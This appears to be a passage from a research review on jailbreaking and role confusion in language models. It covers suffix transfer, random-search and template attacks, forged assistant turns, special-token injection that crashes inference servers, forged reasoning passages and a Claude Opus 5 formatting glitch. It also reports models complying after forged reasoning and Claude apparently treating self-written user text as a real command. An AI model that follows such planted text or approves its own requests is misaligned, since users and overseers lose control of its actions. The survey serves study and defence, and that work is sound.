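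An attacker who can only exchange text with a deployed model can't measure a suffix's push on it, because that requires access to the model's activations. The attacker could select suffixes with a large push on an open model, but this would help only if the deployed model reacts similarly. Choosing suffixes that were found using similar requests doesn't seem to be a good substitute. Similarity between the new request and the one used in the search explained less than 5% of the variation in success on each of the four models.

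### Attacks on text and attacks on internal numbers

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that an attack on the input, such as a text suffix, can transfer between models because every model receives the same text. An attack that directly changes a model's internal numbers usually can't, because models represent the same information in different ways.

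Their proof uses two networks that give identical outputs. The first represents an input x as a list of H numbers, φ(x), and calculates its output as w · φ(x). The second stores the same list rotated by a matrix Q, and its output weights undo the rotation. Changing the input affects both outputs equally. But suppose an attacker adds a small change δ to the internal numbers instead. The first output then changes by w · δ, and the second by w · (Qδ). With a random rotation, the best attack on the first network has an average strength on the second of roughly

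√(2 / (πH))

of the original. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea using soft prompts on eight language models. A soft prompt is a series of embeddings (80 in this experiment) that the search can adjust freely, so they don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. Soft prompts that worked on one model mostly had no effect on others, except where the models' internal representations were already closely aligned.

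For text, they optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tested the suffixes on 14 other such models using prompts without images. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across these models, and tended to be higher on those built on the same underlying language model as the source pair.

An attacker limited to text can't send a soft prompt to a deployed model, because its embeddings don't correspond to characters anyone can type. A GCG suffix can be sent because it is ordinary text, even though the search for it uses the source model's internal numbers. The argument therefore explains why suffixes can transfer, but not how often they will. The two networks in the proof behave identically on every input, whereas two real chat models may agree on ordinary questions and still react differently to a strange string. The wide range of results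 in the image-and-text experiment suggests that this happens often. For text-only language models, Gupta and colleagues didn't run GCG on the eight models they attacked with soft prompts. They compared their results with the 2023 figures for commercial models, which involve different targets and a different scoring method.

### Searching without the weights

Some attackers can avoid transfer by searching on the deployed model itself. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used random search, which doesn't need a gradient. It starts with a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighbouring tokens at random, and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more likely as the first token of the reply. It tries up to 10,000 changes and can restart up to ten times. This requires a service that reveals token probabilities, as OpenAI's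 did for the models tested.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report success on all 50 of their harmful requests for every model in the table below. But they also placed each request in a long, readable template, with rules that prescribed the opening of the reply and banned common refusal phrases. The random string contributed to only some of the results:

| Model | What the reported attack used | Role of the random string |
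|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Template alone | None |
| GPT-4o | Adapted template and random search | Part of the attack |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Template and a prompt transferred from GPT-4 Turbo | Not separated from the wording |
| Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Template and a prefilled opening for the reply | None |
| Llama 2 Chat (three sizes), Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B | Template and random search | Part of the attack |

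Claude's service didn't provide token probabilities, so random search was impossible. It did let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which made a suffix search unnecessary. The results for these five Claude models are therefore evidence about readable prompts and prefilled replies, not unusual tokens. GPT-4, the judge, also wrongly counted several Claude 2.1 replies as successes.

The GPT-4o result is the best evidence here that an optimised string can help against a deployed model, but the 100% success rate applies to the whole combination, including a template written for that model. For the harder requests, the search started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. Isolating the string's effect would also require running the template without a suffix and with a random one.

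The template may also explain a disagreement about Llama 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their strings transferred to some extent from the 7B model to the 13B model, whereas Meade and colleagues saw no reliable transfer between the two. In the template attack, the 13B model receives the readable rules as well as the string, and those rules may account for much of the transfer.

A provider can make this kind of search harder without changing the model. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models relied on logit bias, a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI changed the service so that the setting no longer affected the reported probabilities, and according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, both attacks stopped working. Such a change wouldn't stop attacks that use random typing noise, because they don't need probabilities.

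### Patches, filters and missing failures

None of these suffix experiments included a deployed model released after 2024. Ball and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues attacked only open-weight models. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported a training defence that cut the average success rate of suffix attacks to below 0.01%, also on open-weight models. Neither the 2023 rates for GPT-4 and Claude 2 nor the defence's success on open models shows how safe a current service is.

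Patches can make tests on deployed models hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their examples to stop working. If one of those strings fails today, the provider may have made the model more robust, or it may have blocked only that string and others like it. Testing newly optimised suffixes would help show which happened.

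Filters create a similar problem. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's filter operated in the chat interface but not in the API, the connection that software developers use, so the same model could appear more resistant in chat than through the API. Someone assessing the whole service should count the filter as part of its protection, but a blocked request doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused. Meade and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, citing hidden filters, unknown system prompts and possible patches.

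Failures are also less likely to be published than successes. Suppose a suffix has a 5% chance of transferring to a particular model, and twenty groups each try one. There is a 64% chance that at least one group succeeds (1 − 0.95^20). If only successful groups publish, readers will think transfer is much easier than it is. Meade and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how many times they ran an attack. In their work, two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 Chat models produced no harmful replies even on those models. Computing time also limits the number of runs. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reports that a 500-round search takes about 12 hours on two high-end graphics processors.

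Some successes probably go unreported as well, since an attacker who publishes a working string gives the provider a chance to block it.

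## Can structural tokens or stray formatting make a model lose its role?

Structural tokens can make a model lose its role, and in July 2026 a few stray formatting marks did the same to the newly released Claude Opus 5. Attackers don't have to search for structural tokens as they do for a working suffix, because developers have already trained chat models to treat these tokens as signs of who is speaking. A user who can send them can write the start of the model's reply, and on some servers a short message containing one can crash the software. Blocking the tokens helps, but models also use the text's style and layout to identify the speaker, and a filter can't simply remove those.

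### How a typed marker should reach the model

Each special token in a chat template has its own ID and a written form that a user can type. The tokenizer can convert those typed characters to the special ID or split them into ordinary tokens. Splitting them is much safer, because the model doesn't receive the token it learned to treat as the start of a new turn.

Many tokenizers produce the special ID unless a developer turns this off. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison relays a warning from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Karpathy compares this behaviour to an old attack on websites, in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Willison's example is Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. By default, its tokenizer converts the typed marker for the assistant's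 turn to a single special ID, 32001. With a setting that Hugging Face added to its software library in August 2023, the same characters become six ordinary tokens.

Almost no open-source models switch this setting on, according to *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference. They also say that the software that runs the models won't start with the setting on.

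### Forged turns

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, studied what an attacker could do by changing the template around a request. They write a normal input as

b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins two pieces, b marks the beginning of a turn, r₁ is the user's role label, m is the message, e marks the end of the turn, and r₂ is the assistant's role label. The model starts its reply after r₂. An attacker who controls the whole sequence can add one more piece:

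b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

Here s is the opening of a reply that the model never wrote. In the garden centre example, s could be "Sure, here is a soup recipe", and the model would then tend to continue with the recipe. An adversarial suffix exploits the same weakness, but it has to make the model produce the opening, whereas a forged turn supplies it.

Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out all the markers, so the model received only the request. They tested both changes on the 520 AdvBench requests and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the results. The forged opening in the table was the same few agreeable words for every request.

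| Model | Normal template | No markers | Forged opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not possible | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not possible | 24.2% |

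The wording of the opening also mattered. An opening that repeated the request raised the rate from 8.5% to 83.1% on Claude 2.1 but lowered it from 24.2% to 11.0% on Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's service accepted prefilled replies at the time, so the Claude results probably didn't require typing a special token. A forged opening also made other attacks stronger, raising the success rate of GCG suffixes on Llama 2 from 32.9% to 68.3%.

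The results without markers fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models refuse less when the tokens after the request are missing. But refusal doesn't always depend on the exact tokens a model was trained with. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3 requests in the templates of two other model families, it produced harmful replies only 0.2% and 1.5% of the time. Its refusals seem to have depended on some sign that it was in a conversation, and another family's markers were enough. Vicuna, by contrast, gave harmful replies to 37.9% of requests in a template other than its own.

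Extra training on both attacks cut the success rate of forged openings on Vicuna from 89.4% to 1.9%. The model's score on a test of general conversation fell about 4%, from 6.28 to 6.02, which Jiang and colleagues consider a significant loss. They trained and tested the model on the same kinds of attack, so the defence may not work against others.

Forging a turn is harder in an ordinary chat window because the service puts its own markers around whatever the user types, which break up the forgery. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that still works under these conditions. It reports that Poe and HuggingChat, two platforms that offer open-weight models, passed on to the models any special tokens that users typed.

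In a control experiment in *MetaBreak*, replacing each special token with a random ordinary one cut the attack's success rate by an average of 33 percentage points across four open-weight models, to 28.6%. The special tokens therefore accounted for much of the attack's success, and the wording and layout of the forged conversation presumably accounted for the rest. Not all of these successes were dangerous. For example, one of the requests on which the attack did better than its rivals was for a lease contract for a house in New Jersey.

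Zhu and colleagues also found that removing special tokens from users' messages is not a complete defence, because some ordinary tokens have embeddings so close to those of special tokens that they affect the model in a similar way. Finding these tokens requires access to the model's embeddings, so this substitution works only on open-weight models. The attack also couldn't reach chatbots that run on proprietary models, because outsiders don't know their templates. But developers who use such a model through an API send it a structured conversation, and the service inserts the special tokens itself. Zhu and colleagues report that they could exploit this on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 without typing a special token, so filtering special tokens out of the text would not have stopped them.

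### Messages that crash the server

Some special tokens stand for an image or a video. Normally the server software inserts one when a user uploads a file. Ding and colleagues sent such tokens in plain text messages, with no file attached, to several programs that run language models.

vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, counts the video tokens in the input and looks up the dimensions of one video for each token. If there is no video, the lookup fails and the program crashes. A single message was enough to crash vLLM or Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, one message corrupted the program's internal state and the next one crashed it. One running copy may serve hundreds of users, so a crash can cut off all of them.

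Ding and colleagues reported the problem in July and August 2025. By the time of their talk, vLLM had fixed it, and Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had fixed it in their cloud services. Four other projects, including Ollama and TensorRT-LLM, had not responded. Meta classed the problem as one that affects only the user who sends the message.

These crashes are failures of the software around the model, so they aren't evidence about refusal or persona. A more serious fault would let one user read or alter another's conversation. Ding and colleagues searched for such a fault with an automated tool and found none, but they describe this as a first test from the outside and call for closer research.

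### Text that sounds like another speaker

Even if a service splits every typed marker into ordinary tokens, a user can still imitate the style of another speaker, such as the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models recognise speakers largely by style, and that this explains why prompt injection works. Willison (2026) wrote about the paper in June and called some of the resulting jailbreaks "very concerning".

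To measure which speaker a model attributes a text to, Ye and colleagues took passages from web pages and wrapped identical copies in the markers for five roles. The roles were the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and the output of a tool such as a web browser. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations which markers surrounded a token. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token t with activations hₜ, they define

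CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

as the probability that the classifier gives to the reasoning role. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they reply.) "Userness" is the same measure for the user's role.

The researchers tried the classifier on a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. When they put the entire conversation inside the user's markers, the reasoning still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%. They found a similar pattern in 200 real conversations on each of four open-weight models. When they relabelled users' messages as the output of a tool, their Userness stayed between 76% and 88%.

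This suggested an attack in which another language model writes a passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker adds the passage to the user's message. Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. At most 4% of requests succeeded without the passage. With it, 17% to 52% succeeded on the three GPT-5 models, and more than 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

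The argument in the forged passage hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the experimenters reworded the passages to keep the argument and remove the typical style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They report in their plain-language account that replacing "The user" with "The request" alone lowered success by 19%. This is a token-level effect because the words changed while the meaning stayed much the same, although every token involved is common.

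The rewording experiment is good evidence that style affects whether a model complies, but the evidence that it does so by changing which speaker the model perceives is weaker. Success rose from 9% for the forged passages with the lowest CoTness to 90% for those with the highest, but the 626 passages included both the originals and the reworded versions, so part of this rise repeats the difference between the two groups. Ye and colleagues also did not change CoTness directly inside the model to see whether refusals returned.

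A second experiment avoids the problem of mixed groups. The experimenters hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages that a model had to summarise. They introduced the command in 212 ways, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% to 70% as the Userness of the command increased, and the link remained when they controlled for which speaker the introduction named. This is still a correlation, but it's harder to explain by wording alone.

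The classifier results also don't show that models ignore the markers. Style and markers leave a similar trace in a model's activity, but the markers may leave other traces that the model uses. Most of the models did resist a plain fake command in a web page. Ye and colleagues think this is because the models have memorised common attacks. They may be right, but the experiments don't rule out that the markers helped.

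Ye and colleagues report in their plain-language account, last updated in June 2026, that the largest closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They believe the models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, an attacker who imitates it better might still succeed.

### The word that ChatGPT repeated until it stopped chatting

A model can also leave its role when the prompt contains no forged speaker. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied exactly from the model's training data.

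Nasr and colleagues had been looking for a way to make the model go back to simply continuing text, as it did before its chat training. A long run of one word probably helps because it looks nothing like a conversation, so it is less likely to trigger the behaviour the model learned as an assistant. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarises the work, reports that ChatGPT produced memorised training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use.

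In this early case, a deployed model lost its assistant role after a request that used only ordinary words. The attack exposed private text, but it didn't give the attacker a new persona or an answer to a forbidden question. The result applies to ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished document

On 27 July 2026, users of X began to share strange replies from Claude Opus 5. If a message looked like the start of something longer, the model sometimes continued it instead of answering. A blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things investigated this in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), making 649 calls to the model through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, and 720 through Anthropic's API.

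The simplest trigger was a message of three hyphens. In Markdown, a common notation for formatting plain text, three hyphens produce a dividing line. Opus 5 sometimes replied that the message seemed empty, and sometimes wrote an essay, a short story or a technical specification. Across ten identical calls, the replies ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

Two hash signs, which start a heading in Markdown, produced an average of 1,849 tokens, and three hyphens produced 1,326. One or two hyphens produced fewer than 100, usually a remark that the message was empty. The blogger concludes that the trigger is Markdown grammar. The results don't quite fit that explanation, because a lone row of equals signs has no function in standard Markdown but still triggered the effect, while a lone "1." starts a list and did not. The test also used only 72 calls for about fifteen inputs, and identical calls vary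 too much for so few to rank the inputs reliably. Perhaps the marks that triggered the effect are those that often come at the top of a document or between its parts.

Messages that broke off in the middle provide stronger evidence. One consisted of the first lines of a blog file and ended with the word "post". Some replies began with "_id", completing "post_id", a plausible next entry in such a file, so the model was evidently continuing the user's exact text. When a sentence of plain prose broke off in the middle of a word, Opus 5 pointed out in all 12 calls that the message was incomplete, but it continued a document heading that broke off in a similar way. The layout therefore mattered as well as the missing ending.

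Instructions from the developer could prevent the problem. Through Anthropic's API, with no system prompt, the model responded to three hyphens by writing a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." hardly helped, with 9 documents in 12 calls. But when the model was told in a one-line prompt that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote no documents in 24 calls and asked for clarification every time. The difference is large, but the prompt may not work every time. If the true rate of documents were 12%, about one in twenty sets of 24 calls would still contain none.

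Without a system prompt, letting the model reason before it replied made no clear difference, and it produced documents in 10 of 12 calls. With the short "helpful assistant" prompt, reasoning reduced the number to 1 in 12. The blogger suggests that reasoning helps only if the model already has some sign that it's in a conversation. This resembles the *ChatBug* result for Llama 3, which also seemed to need such a sign.

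About 77 of the 720 calls to Anthropic's API (10.7%) ended instead with the service's refusal signal, nearly all after an unfinished document. The oddest case was an incomplete title for a numbered maintenance log that mentioned a cartographer. The service refused it in all 12 calls, but never when the blogger removed the number or changed the cartographer to a blacksmith. The usage records showed 45 to 70 tokens of output that the user never received, so a separate check had probably interrupted the model after it started to write.

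These refusals are a clear example of unusual input making a model reject a harmless request. The blogger chose the inputs to provoke odd behaviour, so the 10.7% figure is not the rate for ordinary use.

In a few runs, the confusion went the other way. Opus 5 wrote a message from an imaginary user who was learning to make mooncakes, began to reason about it as if a real user had sent it, and then gave advice on the dough. Markers of this kind appeared in about 1% of the outputs. Ye and colleagues report that Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as one. They consider this especially risky for AI agents that need a user's permission to act, because a model could in effect approve its own request.

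### Why it wrote the user's side

Several users feared that Opus 5 was showing them other people's conversations. In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) collects several hundred such replies and considers a leak very unlikely. Many replies used Claude's favourite phrases even when they were supposed to come from a user. Others invented events around details from Nicholls's saved memories, such as a brother's name and the topic of a research paper, which a stranger's chat would not contain.

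*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the LessWrong post that Tang and colleagues cite, proposes instead that Opus 5 was acting like a base model, which has no chat training and just continues text. The post's trigger is a few common words and a dash, not a glitch token. The base-model explanation is partly right, since Opus 5 did continue the text, but a pure base model would be less likely to write so much in Claude's style or to end some replies by answering as Claude.

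Chat models can write users' messages very well. *Magpie* (2024) gave chat models only the part of the template that opens the user's turn. The models wrote plausible requests, which the researchers used to train other models. Trained on no more than 400,000 examples, these models did better in the paper's tests than official versions trained on more than ten million.

In *Magpie*, writing the user's message is the correct continuation, because the template stops just after the user's turn begins. Opus 5 presumably received a complete template, in which the user's turn had ended and its own had started, but it continued the user's text anyway. If the theory of role confusion is right, the layout of the message influenced the model more than the markers did, much as style did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this on Opus 5, because the test requires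 the model's activations.

### Was it a jailbreak?

The blogger says it wasn't, and gives two examples. In one, Opus 5 wrote a long dialogue, without being asked, arguing that removing a model's constraints doesn't set it free. In the other, a fake system message said the model was a different character with a hidden self, and it declined to play along. These examples show what the model wrote about its own limits, but they don't test whether it would keep to them.

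A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* claims that the effect can make the model act against its guardrails, but gives no example. Nicholls takes a position between the two. Some replies contained distressing scenes, including one about suicide, and hostile statements in Claude's voice that the usual assistant would hardly have written. Other replies contained attempted jailbreaks by an imaginary user, and in these Claude never gave in when it appeared as itself. Most ended with the user's request. Nicholls often added the opening of a fake reasoning passage to the message, so some of the more extreme replies may owe as much to that as to the unfinished text. (Some replies also spoke as a secret being behind the assistant, a theme with a history of its own.)

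An unfinished document could plausibly work as a jailbreak, because a model that is completing it may never reach the point of deciding whether to help. However, the refusal signals show that at least one safeguard was still active while the model was out of its role. Settling the question would require sending the same harmful requests both alone and inside an unfinished document, and none of these three sources reports such a test.

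The blog's figures also call for some caution because Claude Opus 5, the model under study, ran the tests and drafted the analysis, so it helped decide what to measure and how to explain it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a rival company, reviewed the work and led the blogger to drop two findings. Because the blogger published the test programs and every raw reply, anyone can check the counts, such as 0 documents in 24 calls, and these are more reliable than the explanations.

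Other users had mixed results. One person in the LessWrong discussion failed more than 30 times in Claude's chat interface but succeeded through the API. Another succeeded about 70% of the time after changing the type of dash. A third compared several accounts and suspected that some could not show the effect. Differences in system prompts would explain some of this variation, because the chat interface supplies a system prompt and a bare API call does not. Users also saw the behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, the previous version.

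Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, although Opus 4.8 still responded. Anthropic may have fixed the newer model, but Nicholls wrote that month that the company had not commented publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic retrained the model, changed its instructions or began intercepting such messages.

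## Can unusual tokens give a model a chosen tone or persona?

Unusual tokens can affect the tone of a reply. One GPT-3 token drew dark stories and poems, and optimised strings have made chat models swear. Claude Opus 5 lost its assistant role in July 2026, but nobody had chosen what would replace it. None of these cases shows that typing odd tokens can give an unaltered model a chosen character that lasts through a conversation. Reliable control comes from triggers that someone planted in the model by training or altering it.

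### The dark stories about " petertodd"

The token " petertodd" was one of the glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found in January 2023. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) describes asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat odd strings. On a whim, he added "immediately!" to a request for " petertodd" to make it less polite, and the model spelled out a sentence complaining that nothing is fair in a world of madness. The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with the other glitch tokens.

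Watkins then ran dozens of prompts about the token on three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, davinci-instruct-beta, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback. He usually saved 250 completions per prompt, mostly at temperature 0.7, and added some at temperature zero. For some prompts he also ran control strings. He published the files, so readers can compare the examples in the post with the full set of completions.

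In one series, he asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a well-known story was most closely related to the token. For the Bible, 101 of 250 replies named Satan, the Devil or Lucifer. Sauron was the top answer for *The Lord of the Rings*, with 78 replies, and the Master, the main villain of *Doctor Who*, was the top answer for that series, with 151. The pattern was weaker for other subjects. Among Hindu deities, for example, Shiva had 58 replies, Vishnu 48 and Brahma 41. The post gives no counts for a control string, so it's unclear how often the model would have named a famous villain for any unfamiliar string.

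Other prompts did have controls. Watkins compared " petertodd" with the near-copy "petertogg" and with " gmaxwell", a glitch token that apparently has a similar origin. He counted how many of text-davinci-003's replies mentioned artificial intelligence:

| Question | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
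| What if it steered human civilisation? | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

The wording was the same in each row, so it can't explain these differences, which are good evidence that the token had associations of its own in this model. But they concern a topic and don't measure how dark the replies were.

The wording of the prompts does explain some of the most extreme outputs. Watkins once asked davinci to complete a sentence about what kind of astronomical object the token would be. He liked part of the reply, which described it as a "self-modifying loop", so he added the reply's first two lines to the prompt and ran it again. The new prompt, which now included the model's own strange text, reliably produced malevolent speeches. In a simulated interview, he told the model in his questions that it had elements of "a dark wizard" and "a terrifying monster". He notes that the result is not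 very surprising.

Selected examples can also make a theme look more consistent than it is. When davinci-instruct-beta continued a tale about " petertodd", almost 20% of 250 completions involved a quest to rule or destroy the world, which is a large share but still a minority. Even a theme that appeared in only 4% of the completions would supply ten examples, enough to fill a page. Watkins does mention poems with the opposite mood and many about cryptocurrency.

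The cryptocurrency points to a likely source. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a follow-up to the first post on glitch tokens, traces the token to a Bitcoin developer's user name and notes that completions often refer to Bitcoin and online controversy. Watkins stresses that he means the token, not any person. If a token appears in only a few training texts and many of those are quarrels, the model may learn little about it beyond hostility. Watkins also suspects that the large amount of trolling in GPT-3's training data helped shape the token's character. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

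Further training changed the tone, so someone who had picked " petertodd" for its sinister voice would not have got that voice from the next version of the model. When asked at temperature zero what " petertodd" is the archetype of, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta described an antihero, while text-davinci-003 described a hero. Answers to the character quizzes also became milder, with the robot C-3PO named as the token's counterpart in *Star Wars*. Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd" 2,000 times. Only twelve of the poems mentioned " petertodd", while 1,042 mentioned " Leilan", a mobile game character whom the model usually portrayed as a goddess.

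ChatGPT stopped reacting to the token on 14 February 2023. Watkins first thought OpenAI had patched it, but in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024) he doubts that the change was aimed at glitch tokens. He thinks ChatGPT most likely began to receive the name as three ordinary tokens, after which it wrote bland verse about a Bitcoin developer. If so, the strange poetry depended on the single token rather than the spelling of the name, although other changes to the model at the same time could have contributed.

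These outputs tell us more about how the model treats a subject than about its own persona. Most of the prompts ask about " petertodd", and a model can write a grim poem about it without adopting a persona, just as it can write one about Dracula. In the simulated interviews, the model spoke as the character, but the prompt had set up the scene and labelled the speaker. A persona would also have to appear in answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make soup.

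### Do symbols awaken a hidden character?

A more popular claim is that the right symbols can wake a conscious being inside a chatbot. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners seemed to be under the influence of such a character, which Lopez calls a "Spiral Persona". Most cases began with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and they became common in April 2025. The personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and often decorated their messages with emoji and alchemical signs.

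Some users started with a "seed", a short prompt that other users had shared to call up the character. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and reports that about half the time they produced a persona "with the right sort of vibe". The trial was informal and had no control, and Lopez knew which prompt had produced each result when judging it. The report is still plausible, because most seeds describe or evoke the persona in words, often inside text that looks like computer code. Chat models readily play a character that a prompt describes, so the words alone could account for these successes.

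The symbols may also be a result of the persona instead of its cause. Lopez treats alchemical triangles as a good sign that such a persona is present, but most of the examples are messages that the persona had already helped to write. If a model associates mystical speech with mystical symbols, it will tend to produce them together. A user who copies a whole message into a new chat transfers both the symbols and the prose, and may attribute the resulting persona to the symbols.

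Lopez tested whether the symbols carry meaning by asking several models to interpret a message made almost entirely of symbols, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 all described it as something about escaping constraints and making connections. Kimi K2 described it as advice on protecting human imagination from machines, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it had no meaning. Lopez concludes that the message does convey some meaning, though poorly, because each emoji stands for roughly the idea it depicts.

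A chain next to a cross can suggest "no chains" to a model much as it would to a person, so a row of emoji may work like a vague prompt written in words. The replies that Lopez prints translate and interpret the symbols rather than speak as an awakened being, although Gemini's is rather solemn. But a request for a translation gives a model a clear task and may keep it in its usual role, so the test doesn't rule out an effect in open conversation. Ruling one out would require sending the symbols without the prose, the prose without the symbols, and the prose with other symbols.

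Long conversations are a likelier cause of these personas than the symbols are. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, emotional and self-reflective conversations of at most 15 turns moved models away from the assistant persona without symbols or a deliberate jailbreak. The same models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing. Users who "awaken" a chatbot have often talked to it at length about its inner life, and some credit ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which could carry the persona into a new conversation.

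### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

Although alchemical signs probably don't work by magic, a model can respond to text that makes little sense to people. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts with the same effect as ordinary ones. They took a readable prompt p*, sampled 100 replies to it, and used a version of GCG to find a prompt p that made those same replies as likely as possible. They measured the remaining difference as

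d(p*, p) = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)]

where the average is over replies to the original prompt. It would be zero if both prompts led to exactly the same distribution of replies.

A nonsense prompt can match the effect of a particular prompt better than a fair paraphrase does. In one example, the original prompt was a request to describe how stars form. From 100 replies to it, GPT-4 suggested a sensible question about what creates new stars. That question's distance from the original was 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the garbled "twin". This means the model typically gave the original replies about 12 million times less probability with the readable question than with the original prompt, but only about 80 times less with the twin. These ratios are for whole replies of many tokens, where small differences in each token multiply.

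Across 100 prompts on Vicuna 7B, the twin was closer than GPT-4's suggestion 92% of the time. But the search had started from that suggestion, which gave the twin an advantage. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the twin was closer only 54% of the time. Many twins also keep recognisable pieces of the topic, such as the word "stars" in the one about star formation, which may be why they transfer so well to other models. When Melamed and colleagues tested the 100 Vicuna twins on other models, 62 received the top mark for answering the original prompt on GPT-4 and 36 did on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 on Vicuna itself.

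Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, deleted and replaced tokens in such prompts to see which ones mattered. They worked mainly with Pythia 6.9B, a model without chat training, and collected 208 ten-token prompts that each made it produce one exact sentence or phrase. In 73% of cases, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. They could hardly ever delete or replace the last token, which often led naturally into the first word of the continuation. Some of the other tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were loose keywords, and the substitutes that worked tended to be related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

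Melamed and colleagues had found instead that twins depend on nearly all their tokens, even the strange ones. The two studies used different tests. Melamed and colleagues replaced each token with the same "unknown" marker, which may disturb the model more than a well-chosen substitute would. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens at each position and counted how many left the output unchanged. The tokens they had guessed were important had fewer working substitutes, with a median of two compared with fifteen for the others.

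An evil twin for a persona is conceivable. Someone could sample replies to the instruction "answer as a gruff ship's cook" on many topics, then search for a garbled prompt that makes all of those replies likely. Melamed and colleagues propose, as future work, a similar prompt that would make a model write emails on new topics in a particular person's style. But their experiments matched one instruction at a time, and a persona would have to hold for questions not used in the search. If the resulting string contained pieces of "ship" and "cook", it would also partly be a misspelled version of the original instruction.

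### Strings that make a model swear, stop or refuse

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, used GCG to force behaviours other than harmful help, mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 replies to each string and measured how much of the target text appeared. Some strings could contain only tokens without letters, so the results bear on whether symbols alone can control a model:

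| Forced behaviour | Strings of letters and symbols | Strings without letters |
|---|---|---|
| Print a set series of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| End the reply before it starts | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat the hidden system prompt | 69% and 73% | 80% |
| Promise a customer a full refund | 91–100% | 10% |

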